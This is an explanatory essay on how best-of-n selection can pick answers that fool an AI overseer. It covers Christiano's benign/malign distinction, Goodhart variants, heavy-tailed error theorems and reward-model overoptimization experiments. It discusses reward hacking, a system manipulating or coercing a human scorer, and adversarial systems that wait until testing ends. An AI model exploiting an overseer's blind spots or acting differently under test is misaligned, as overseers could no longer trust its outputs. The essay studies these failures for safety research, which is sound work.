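# When a search with no intent fools an AI overseer: is the failure benign or malign?

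## What do "benign" and "malign" mean for an AI system under oversight?

A common way to get a better answer from an AI system is to ask for many answers and keep the best. One component, the sampler, produces candidate answers without access to their scores. An overseer, which may be a person, a model or both, scores them, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates. It is one form of selection, which means keeping or discarding candidates according to the overseer's score. Selection works well when better answers get higher scores. But if the overseer's judgment is flawed, the winner may be a fooling answer, which is a bad answer that scores highly because of the flaw.

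Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, sometimes divide failures into benign ones, which come from error or incompetence, and malign ones, in which something optimises towards a bad result. An answer that fools an overseer without anyone intending it to is hard to place in either category.

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether she can leave her flat at the end of March. She gave notice on 10 January and her lease requires three months, so she can't leave until 10 April. A language model drafts a hundred replies, and nearly all of them are correct. In one, the model mixes up the lease's clauses and writes that clause 14(b), which is about bicycle storage, cuts the notice period to two months for long-standing tenants. The overseer is a second model, which has learned from thousands of good legal letters that exact citations go with correct answers,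 and it does not look the clause up. The incorrect reply has the most exact citation of the hundred, so the overseer ranks it first and it goes to the tenant.

It is hard to blame any part of this system for the failure. The sampler made a common kind of language model error, and would have made it just as often without an overseer. The overseer applied the same standard to every draft, and that standard works reasonably well on most letters. The selection rule compared a hundred scores and returned the draft with the highest. Yet a person who searched the same hundred drafts for the one that would fool the overseer would have chosen the same letter, and that would be fraud.

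Selection also makes harm to the tenant more likely. Suppose that one draft in a hundred, on average, contains the false citation, and that the overseer always prefers such a draft. A tenant who receives a single unscored draft has a 1% chance of getting the bad advice. If the tenant instead receives the overseer's top choice from a hundred drafts, that chance rises to about 63%, even though the sampler and the overseer are the same.

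A human overseer can have the same kind of weakness. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that writes stories for a person to score and learns to write whatever it expects to score highly. A system much smarter than its reader might manipulate or coerce the reader into giving a high score. A less capable one could still plagiarize, since copying a story can be easier than detecting the copy. The system will write good stories only if the person understands what it did well enough to score it correctly. It is a little easier to blame than the sampler in the lease case, because it has an objective that refers to the score. The bad letter wins in the lease case even though the sampler has no such objective.

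### How to build a stronger overseer

The obvious remedy is an overseer that looks things up. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to build one that stays ahead of the model it supervises, and the terms "benign" and "malign" are important to that proposal.

Its first ingredient is amplification, which builds a stronger, slower overseer by letting a person or model consult many copies of a weaker model. In Christiano's illustration, a person has an hour to think about a question and can consult the model thousands of times. The person's conclusion is the amplified system's answer. For the lease, one copy could read the notice clause and report "three months", another could find the date on the tenant's letter, and a third could search for later amendments. No copy has to understand the whole dispute, because the person combines their findings. The amplified overseer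 learns about the bicycles if the person thinks to have a copy read clause 14(b), but otherwise it misses them just as the small overseer does.

Amplification can take an hour of a person's time and thousands of model calls to produce one answer. Distillation avoids repeating that work by training a fast model to reproduce the amplified system's behaviour or to earn its approval. The fast model then becomes the assistant in the next round of amplification, and the overseer and the model become more capable in turn. Even in training, the overseer can check only a small share of the model's runs. In Christiano's example of a tolerable budget, the overseer costs a thousand times as much to run as the model, and training consults it once for every ten thousand model runs, which would add about 10% to the total cost. A learned reward function scores the other runs. It is a model of the overseer's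 judgment, so it adds its own errors to the overseer's.

HCH, which stands for the deliberately recursive "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification. In it, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could run it, but it is useful as a thought experiment about what amplification would compute if distillation never lost anything. In the stricter version, each copy answers one question and disappears, while a looser version lets the person return to a copy and continue the conversation.

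Christiano hopes an inductive argument can show that if the starting point is benign, every later agent in the sequence will be benign too. That argument depends heavily on what "benign" means.

### A window, and two kinds of failure

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, pressed Christiano on this point in an online discussion. Dai thought an AI clearly could not be benign if it led its overseer to false philosophical conclusions, either by its own actions or by letting hostile messages from other AIs through. Christiano disagreed about the hostile messages, replying that a window is benign but won't protect you from inputs that will drive you crazy. He uses "malign" to mean just "actively optimizing for something bad", which excludes an AI that spoils somebody's thinking, or even blows up the world, through incompetence. As for the AI's own actions,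 he was willing to call an agent benign if it was trying to help the user deliberate in the way the user would prefer, and he treated the possibility that the deliberation still goes badly as a separate problem.

In the lease example, a sampler on its own is quite like a window, because it lets through good and bad letters in the proportions in which they occur, and one in a hundred is bad. Best-of-n lets through only the most persuasive of a hundred letters. It still has no intent, but its effect on the person who receives the letter is no longer like a window's, so the remark about windows does not settle whether "benign" applies to it.

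In February 2018 Christiano spelled the distinction out further, this time for failures. In a benign failure the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or it may end up serving an outside attacker, much as a computer with a security hole does. In a malign failure the system goes on behaving competently but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. (Usage varies: one later proposal for an AI in a sealed room calls the AI benign if it has no goals outside the room, with no promise about what it does to the mind of the operator inside.)

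The distinction matters to Christiano because malign failures consistently push towards whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they go wrong, whereas benign failures, he wrote, "don't systematically disfavor human values". He therefore regards malign failures as an existential risk by themselves. A benign failure can be just as deadly, but only in combination with a dangerous situation; his example elsewhere is a well-meaning but unreliable system that takes part in decisions about nuclear weapons. He hopes to exclude malign failures altogether, but thinks it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign ones in the worst case, and he expects reliability to improve as systems become more competent.

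The definition contains two tests, one about what is going on inside the system and one about which way its errors lean. They usually give the same result, because a confused system makes scattered mistakes and a system with a bad goal makes mistakes that serve that goal. In the lease case they give different results. The wrong letter began as a mistake, with no intelligence behind it that served an unintended goal. But the sampler's mistakes that reach the tenant are disproportionately the ones the overseer can't see.

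Christiano had noticed a similar problem. Suppose a system predicts what a person prefers, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly off, he pointed out, the system becomes an adversarial optimiser, with its intelligence directed at something other than what the person really wants. In such a design, incompetence does systematically disfavour human values, which blurs the line between benign and malign. He hoped to make the line clearer by aiming for corrigible systems, roughly those that leave people able to correct them, instead of systems that go for the optimum, though he called this hope highly speculative. The lease case is a small instance of the same design, with the overseer's score in place of the predicted preferences and a hundred draft letters in place of all possible strategies.

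### Trying and optimising

Two months later, in April 2018, Christiano published a definition of alignment that many people in the field have since adopted. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when A is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is aligned but mistaken. In philosophers' terms, Christiano intends the phrase *de dicto*, meaning that A is aiming at "what H wants" under that description, whatever it turns out to be. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even accidentally build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

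Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the definition because it splits the work into building a system that is trying to do what people want and then making it competent enough to succeed. He thought the most urgent difficulties were in motivation. Dai was less happy with the split because it classed problems he considered urgent as problems of competence, which would make them look less important. One of his examples closely resembles the lease. Even AIs that are sincerely working out how to make the world better for people could, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples on human values, meaning inputs for which people's sense of what is good gives the wrong answer. Such an AI would pass Christiano's test, but its search would still tend to end up where human judgment is weakest.

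Dai's example includes an AI that tries to do something, but best-of-n need not. If the sampler is trying to do anything, it is trying to write a plausible letter. The rule that returns the largest of a hundred numbers does not represent the tenant or the overseer, and it does not choose between means to an end. It therefore lacks intent, in the sense of a represented goal that guides the choice of means, which here would be the goal of making the overseer believe something false. It still optimises in the ordinary mathematical sense, because it takes a set of options and a score and returns the option that scores highest. With a thousand drafts instead of a hundred, it would optimise harder without any motive in the procedure growing stronger or changing.

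Christiano knew that words like "trying" were the weak point in his definition. He wrote that it is unclear how to apply "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system, and he warned against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people want to maximise it. The warning also applies to the sampler. Selection may favour letters that fool the overseer even if the sampler has no inclination to write them. Christiano did not need this point for his argument, but evolution also optimised humans without having any motives of its own.

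He also remarked that it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all at very low levels of capability, for instance when an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with the person it is meant to serve. A rule that picks the largest number is well below that level, so the definition of alignment does not apply to it. The definition of "malign" might apply, because it uses "optimizing" where the definition of alignment uses "trying", and the rule does optimise.

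Is the letter about clause 14(b) a malign failure if the only thing in the system that optimised was a comparison of a hundred numbers? The tenant owes the extra rent whichever label applies, but the label might matter a good deal for safety work. Christiano's programme reserves its worst-case guarantees for malign failures. He also thought that looking inside a trained model was much more likely to reveal malign failures than benign ones, because a malign failure has to draw on the model's own intelligence. The distinction may also need revising, perhaps with a further category for cases like this one. In his discussion with Dai, Christiano listed whether "benign" makes sense as an abstraction among the things he did not yet know.

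## How can choosing the best-rated answer fool an overseer when nothing is trying to?

The tenant's letter came from best-of-n, a procedure that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write out in a few lines in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It samples several drafts, scores each one and keeps the draft with the highest score. Only the scoring step involves the overseer. The sampler would produce the same drafts whoever scored them, and the comparison step uses only the scores, not the text of the letters. So if the winning letter happens to fit a weakness in this particular overseer, the fit must have come in through the scores. This is confirmed when an overseer that looks up clause 14(b) scores the same hundred letters and a different letter wins.

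### A worked example

Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being correct, a 69.9% chance of being visibly wrong, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong in a way that fools the overseer. The overseer gives correct drafts a score of 0.9, visibly wrong ones 0.2, and fooling ones 1.0. By ordinary standards this is an excellent overseer. On random pairs of drafts, it would rate a bad answer above a good one in only about six pairs out of ten thousand.

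A fooling answer wins whenever at least one of the n drafts is fooling, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A correct answer wins if no draft is fooling and at least one is correct. All n drafts are either correct or visibly wrong with probability 0.999ⁿ, and all are visibly wrong with probability 0.699ⁿ, so a correct answer wins with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ. This is a case of a general formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The probability that a given answer wins is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, raised to the power n, minus the chance that a single draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n.

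| Drafts (n) | Winner correct | Winner visibly wrong | Winner fooling | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 75.7% | 23.9% | 0.4% | 0.73 |
| 16 | 98.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90.5% | under 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 63.2% | 0.96 |

Selection helps a lot at first because it removes the visibly wrong answers. By n = 16 there are almost none left to remove, and each further draft mostly adds another one-in-a-thousand chance of a fooling answer. Sixteen is the best n here, and beyond about 1,200 drafts the tenant would do better with a single unscored draft. But the average winning score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watches only the scores will think the system is still improving.

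The sampler is the same in every row. If the overseer correctly scored fooling answers at 0.2, the winner would be correct 99.7% of the time at n = 16 and almost always at n = 1,000. How much the overseer overrates fooling answers hardly matters. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a fooling answer that scored 0.901 would win just as often as one that scores 1.0.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true quality of best-of-n's winner can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall as in the invented example here, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how good the answers are at each score. As n grows, the winner's quality depends more and more on the answers at the very top of the scale, and eventually on those alone. Quantilisers are meant to avoid this by choosing at random among the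 high-scoring answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the rise and fall as a common trend in real experiments with best-of-n.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of methods that use human ratings to train models or select answers, calls best-of-n a Monte Carlo search for a high score, meaning that it searches by random sampling. The review notes that drawing more samples makes good answers easier to find, and may do the same for answers that exploit the scorer's errors. A developer who checks the overseer on 1,000 random drafts has a 37% chance of seeing no fooling answers, while choosing the best-rated answer from a pool of the same size has a 63% chance of sending a tenant one.

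### How hard does best-of-n select?

Researchers usually measure the strength of this selection by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The formula is for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the sampler's answers. This is the average, over winning answers, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that selection returns the answer, divided by the probability that a single unscored draw does. If selection makes no difference to what comes out, the divergence is zero.

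The formula comes from giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the sampler's output that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1 everywhere. The winner of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of the winner's density to a single draw's is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

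For a given n, the formula gives the same number however good or bad the overseer is, because it measures how far selection has moved the output from what the sampler usually produces, not whether the output has improved. In the worked example, the first 1.8 units raise accuracy from 30% to 98%, and the next four lower it to 37%.

The formula also assumes that the sampler never produces the same answer twice. Many papers used it as an exact equality until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selecting the best of any number of samples can at most make the higher-scoring output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely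 answer is far below 1, so that repeats almost never occur. This is a reasonable assumption for long letters but a bad one for yes-or-no questions. If the three kinds of draft in the worked example were three fixed letters, the true divergence at n = 1,000 would be about 4.2 instead of 5.9.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they found that reinforcement learning, which changes the sampler in response to scores, uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect. A model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a great deal.

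### Four ways for a measure to fail

The worked example is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people select on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who keeps the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold. For the tenant, the goal is a correct letter and the proxy is the overseer's score.

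*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise that raises it. It affects every imperfect measure. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that measures wind speed well within the range it was designed for but reads too low in stronger winds.

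*Causal* Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind, and a teacher who alters marks raises scores without teaching anyone anything. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent, with different goals, who responds to the regulator's choice of proxy. In the standard story, which may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

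Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, so both can occur in best-of-n without a second agent. The worked example is extremal, because up to 0.9 a higher score means a better answer, but a score above 0.9 means a bad one. Gao and colleagues give a more natural case. Longer answers are better throughout the overseer's training data, so the overseer learns to reward length. Selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

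Best-of-n does not alter any of the drafts, so on Manheim and Garrabrant's definition it cannot produce causal Goodhart. The tenant's overseer has confused correlation with causation, since adding a citation to a letter does not make it correct, but Manheim and Garrabrant count such a mistake as regressional or extremal as long as the regulator only selects. Gao and colleagues apply "causal" to this kind of selection too, though they expect its effects to look much like those of regressional Goodhart. The failure would be causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter sense if the developer told the sampler to cite more clauses.

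### Luck in the score

How much harm does ordinary noise do? Write the score as S = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the overseer's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For jointly normal quantities, the average of V at a given score s is a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Since X is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of V, and the variance of S is the sum of the two variances. So

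average of V given S = s  =  s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If value and error vary equally, then on average half of a high score is error. With both variances equal to 1, the best-rated of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 on average, but its true value is only about 1.8. The best-rated of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. The developer will be disappointed each time, but the winner still gets better with more drafts. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. Gao and colleagues conclude that if this were the only kind of Goodhart at work, true quality could never fall as the score rises, so any fall must have another cause.

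A developer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them, but in the normal case this shrinks every score by the same factor, so the same letter still wins. Discounting can change the winner when the errors follow a recognisable pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, gives an example where values are normally distributed with variance 1 and every measurement is off by exactly 10, with equal odds of being too high or too low. A score of 10.5 almost certainly belongs to an answer worth 0.5, and a score of −8 to one worth 2. Picking the highest raw score would miss the better answer, but someone who knew about the error could remove nearly all of it.

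### When the errors have heavy tails

The reassuring result about noise depends heavily on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a few huge outliers can outweigh everything else in the sample.

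Their theorem concerns answers whose score, V + X, is the sum of value V and error X. It assumes that value and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. As the bar t that the score must exceed rises to infinity, the average value of the answers that clear it returns to the average value of all answers, so selection gains nothing in the limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, and value has no upper limit, the average value above the bar grows without bound.

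The result also applies to best-of-n because the winner is statistically equivalent to a single draw that happened to score above the runner-up. Generating more drafts raises the runner-up's score, and therefore the threshold the winner has to beat.

How much an answer's value helps it clear the bar depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the bar is 100 and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. An answer of value 0 needs an error above 100. An answer of value 2 needs an error above 98, which makes it only about 6% more likely to clear the bar. As the bar rises, this advantage shrinks toward zero, so the answers that clear it are nearly a random sample of all answers, distinguished only by very large errors in their favor. With normal errors of variance 1 and a bar of 10, by contrast, an answer of value 2 is about 80 million times as likely to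 clear the bar as an answer of value 0.

The loss may begin well before the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there predicts a slightly worse answer. Moderate selection raises the average value, but stronger selection undoes the improvement.

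Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two small, openly available reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with both models, and 16,000 strings from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, although one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for extreme scores and found only small gains. These results are evidence about scores, not directly about overseers' errors, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a poor way to explore the far tail. A scoring system with a fixed maximum cannot have heavy tails in the technical sense.

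### Errors that go with bad answers

The overseer in the worked example has a fixed maximum of 1.0, yet it does worse than no overseer once n passes about 1,200. Heavy tails cannot explain this, because the theorem about them assumes that the error is independent of the answer's value, so the worst outcome it allows in the limit is a winner of average quality. Here, every large positive error belongs to a bad answer. A false citation is both persuasive and wrong because it relies on a made-up clause that would settle the matter.

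Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this kind is the likeliest reason why experiments find quality falling even though reward models look light-tailed. They also show that fairly innocent-looking forms of it are enough. Suppose that an overseer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, and makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, about answers in the middle band, where value lies between −1 and 1. On average its errors cancel at every level of value. But a sufficiently high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one, and so strong selection delivers mediocrity. (They give the limiting value as 0, whereas a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middle band. Either way it stops improving.)

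Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases in which the error and the goal are dependent. If both are normal with covariance c, the slope in the earlier formula becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive, so selection still helps. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, if the error has variance 4, the goal has variance 1 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a higher score predicts a worse answer even though the error and the goal are both normal.

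Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large precisely when the goal is small. Selecting on the score then drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. Oddly, in this example the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail is not a safe harbour either. (Their "benign" Goodhart has nothing to do with Christiano's benign failures. It means that score and goal become uncorrelated among the top scores while the goal goes on rising.)

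When answers fool the overseer, it is natural to assume that its errors depend on the quality of the answer. If an overseer gave undeserved high marks to good and bad letters alike, selection would help less, but the tenant would usually still get a decent letter. The damaging flaws are those that raise the marks of bad answers but not good ones.

### Adversarial results without an adversary

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, best-of-n with a blind sampler cannot produce adversarial Goodhart, because there is no other agent. The definition is slightly awkward here. The online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected that regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical concepts while adversarial Goodhart is about agents, though its author was unsure how much this mattered and later more or less accepted it. The distinction matters here because the statistical result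 of an adversary's work can appear without an adversary.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the adversary makes the regulator's error coincide with the adversary's own aims among the cases that the regulator will select. The connection may be invisible over the full range of cases. In the worked example, which has the same structure, score and correctness have a correlation of 0.997 over all drafts, enough to satisfy almost any developer. Among drafts that score 0.9 or more, the correlation is −1. A forger who had studied the overseer could hardly have produced a more misleading pattern, but this one comes from a sampler that simply makes a certain mistake once in a thousand drafts.

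The forger, who has to know about the flaw, needs to write only one letter, while best-of-n can find a fooling answer without that knowledge but has to draw about a thousand letters on average. Sampling can therefore substitute for knowledge, but the number of drafts it needs depends on how often the sampler makes a mistake that exploits the flaw. If that happened once in a billion drafts, only about one pool of 1,000 in a million would contain such a mistake, while the forger would still succeed with the first letter. This limits what blind search can do, though the limit weakens as drafts become easier to generate.

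*Embedded Agency* makes the stronger claim that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to come across elements that carry out adversarial strategies. This seems more plausible when the candidates are computer programs or long-term plans than when they are letters to a tenant, since the letter about clause 14(b) carries out no strategy. A program can model its evaluator and respond to it, so a search that selects such a program adds a second agent to the system. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to happen only when the optimisation is powerful. They think that, roughly, regressional effects appear first as optimisation increases, followed by causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones, so solving the early problems is poor evidence of having solved the later ones.

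They also point out that adversaries are hard to catch in testing because they have a reason to wait until the tests are over. A blind sampler produces fooling answers at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it. But the complete system can still change abruptly between testing and use. If the developer tests it with 16 drafts per question and then releases it with 1,000, the share of tenants who get a fooling answer rises from 1.6% to 63%.

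## What has repeated sampling done to automated judges in experiments?

To find out how many drafts are too many, a developer needs a second judgment of each winning draft, independent of the one that selected it. People could provide this, but it would be expensive because the pools run to thousands of answers per question and the effects are often small. Most researchers use a cheaper stand-in for the truth, such as a larger model, the answer key to a mathematics test or a more thorough set of software tests.

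### A large model in place of the truth

In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a larger model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model ranked pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote candidate answers, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model graded that answer.

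As n grew, the winner's gold score rose and later fell. A short formula fits the curve:

R = d × (α − βd)

R is the winner's average gold score minus the average gold score of a single random draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. α sets how steeply quality climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n, so the second point can take far more draws to reach than the first. If quality peaked at n = 16, the formula would put the winner back at the level of a random draw at about n = 4,200.

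Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts. They then tested whether it could predict results for pools of up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. α and β change smoothly with proxy size, and β shrinks as the proxy grows, so the peak comes later and is higher. If the formula holds, a larger proxy delays the downturn but doesn't prevent it, because any β above zero eventually brings the curve down. More training data also helped once a proxy had seen about 2,000 comparisons (with fewer, it hardly beat chance), but the pattern was less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data.

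The weak point of this design is that the gold model stands in for human judges. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may well share some of their blind spots. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as a good one. The design also leaves out the mistakes people make when they rate answers. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same ratings would presumably have given that behavior a high score.

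### Programs that pass the wrong tests

Computer programs allow a stricter standard of truth. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks that each come with a set of tests. They treated these tests as the overseer, and much longer sets that other researchers had already written for the same tasks as the truth. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

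One task was to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the short tests contained only whole numbers. This is the same kind of accident as the letter about clause 14(b).

Here the overseer accepts or rejects and does not rank, and this changes the shape of the curve. Suppose that a model writes a correct program with probability p, that every correct program passes, and that a fraction f of the incorrect ones pass too. Then the share of accepted programs that are correct is

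p / (p + f(1 − p)).

This ceiling does not depend on the number of drafts. If p is 30% and f is 5%, about 90% of accepted programs are correct, however many drafts are sampled. More drafts only make it more likely that the overseer accepts one. Iyengar (2026) proves the exact version for a single task and a single sampler in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the overseer accepts at least one draft, so a correct answer never becomes less likely as n grows.

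The tenant's overseer shows how much the rule for choosing a letter can matter. If it passed every letter that scored 0.9 or more and the system sent one of those at random, 99.7% of the letters sent would be correct, whether there were 16 drafts or 1,000. When the system sends the top-scoring letter from 1,000 drafts, only 37% are correct. A random choice among the hundreds of passing letters would rarely land on one that fools the overseer, but best-of-n selects such a letter whenever it scores highest.

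The ceiling is lower for weaker models. With the same tests, a model that is right 5% of the time would have a ceiling of 51%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for answers that developers collect as training data, and also concludes that the risk is higher for weaker models. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

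A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests are less likely to catch the ones it makes. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs of 17 models and found that the short tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The stronger model's accepted programs are still more likely to be correct. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% (invented figures), sampling until a program passed would have an accuracy ceiling of about 97% for GPT-4o and 88% for Vicuna.

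Stroebl and colleagues did find that scores eventually fell with more attempts, but only when they counted the harm of an incorrect program that passed. They scored a correct program as a gain of 1, no program as 0, and an incorrect program that passed as a loss of up to 8. At a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computation. At a high enough loss, the best number was zero.

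This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Each attempt at a given task has the same odds as the last, but a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. The later attempts all go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be a wrong one that passed by luck. How quickly this happened varied a lot between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. This way of counting seems right for a tenant who would rather hear "ask a lawyer" than get bad advice.

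### The same drafts under four overseers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative recent experiment on best-of-n itself, reported in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew pools of up to 8,192 from them, 50 times over. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; MATH, a harder set; and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. All of these have answer keys, so the experiment didn't need a gold model.

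The overseers were four publicly available reward models, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, which builds on a model with 8 billion. For GSM8K, the table gives the percentage change in accuracy between a single answer drawn without scoring and the top-scoring answer out of 8,192. A change of +100 would mean twice as many correct answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
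|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points, so the smallest gain in the table may be noise. Still, the same drafts from Mistral-7B could make the system 12% less accurate or 64% more accurate, depending only on which judge scored them. With OASST, accuracy on GSM8K first rose above that of a single draft and then fell as the number of drafts grew, while the scores of the selected drafts kept rising.

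The other tests gave similar results. OASST lowered the system's accuracy in nine of the 11 combinations of model and test, though several of those losses are within the margin of error. The three larger reward models raised accuracy in all 11. On MATH, Llama-RM more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy.

A gain at n = 8,192 does not rule out a downturn, since the gain might have been larger at n = 100. But Huang and colleagues report that accuracy kept rising in some of their combinations, and they examined one GSM8K question to see why. ArmoRM made errors on that question, but it scored the best-scoring incorrect answer below the best-scoring correct one, so a large enough pool would always produce a correct winner.

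Size alone does not explain these results. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM did better than the larger ArmoRM with all three models that Huang and colleagues tried. The four reward models were made by different developers and trained on different data, so we cannot tell from the table why some did better than others.

### Small proxies and noisy labels

Khalaf and colleagues reused the gold-model design with much smaller overseers. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model trained on human preferences. In half of the conditions, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

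The rise and fall appeared here too, though not in every case. They note that when a proxy disagrees with the gold model throughout, the best choice is not to select at all. Comparison with Huang and colleagues' results suggests that the downturn is easiest to find when the overseer is weak. But the proxies were tiny even by 2025 standards, so their curves are weak evidence of where the downturn would begin with a good overseer.

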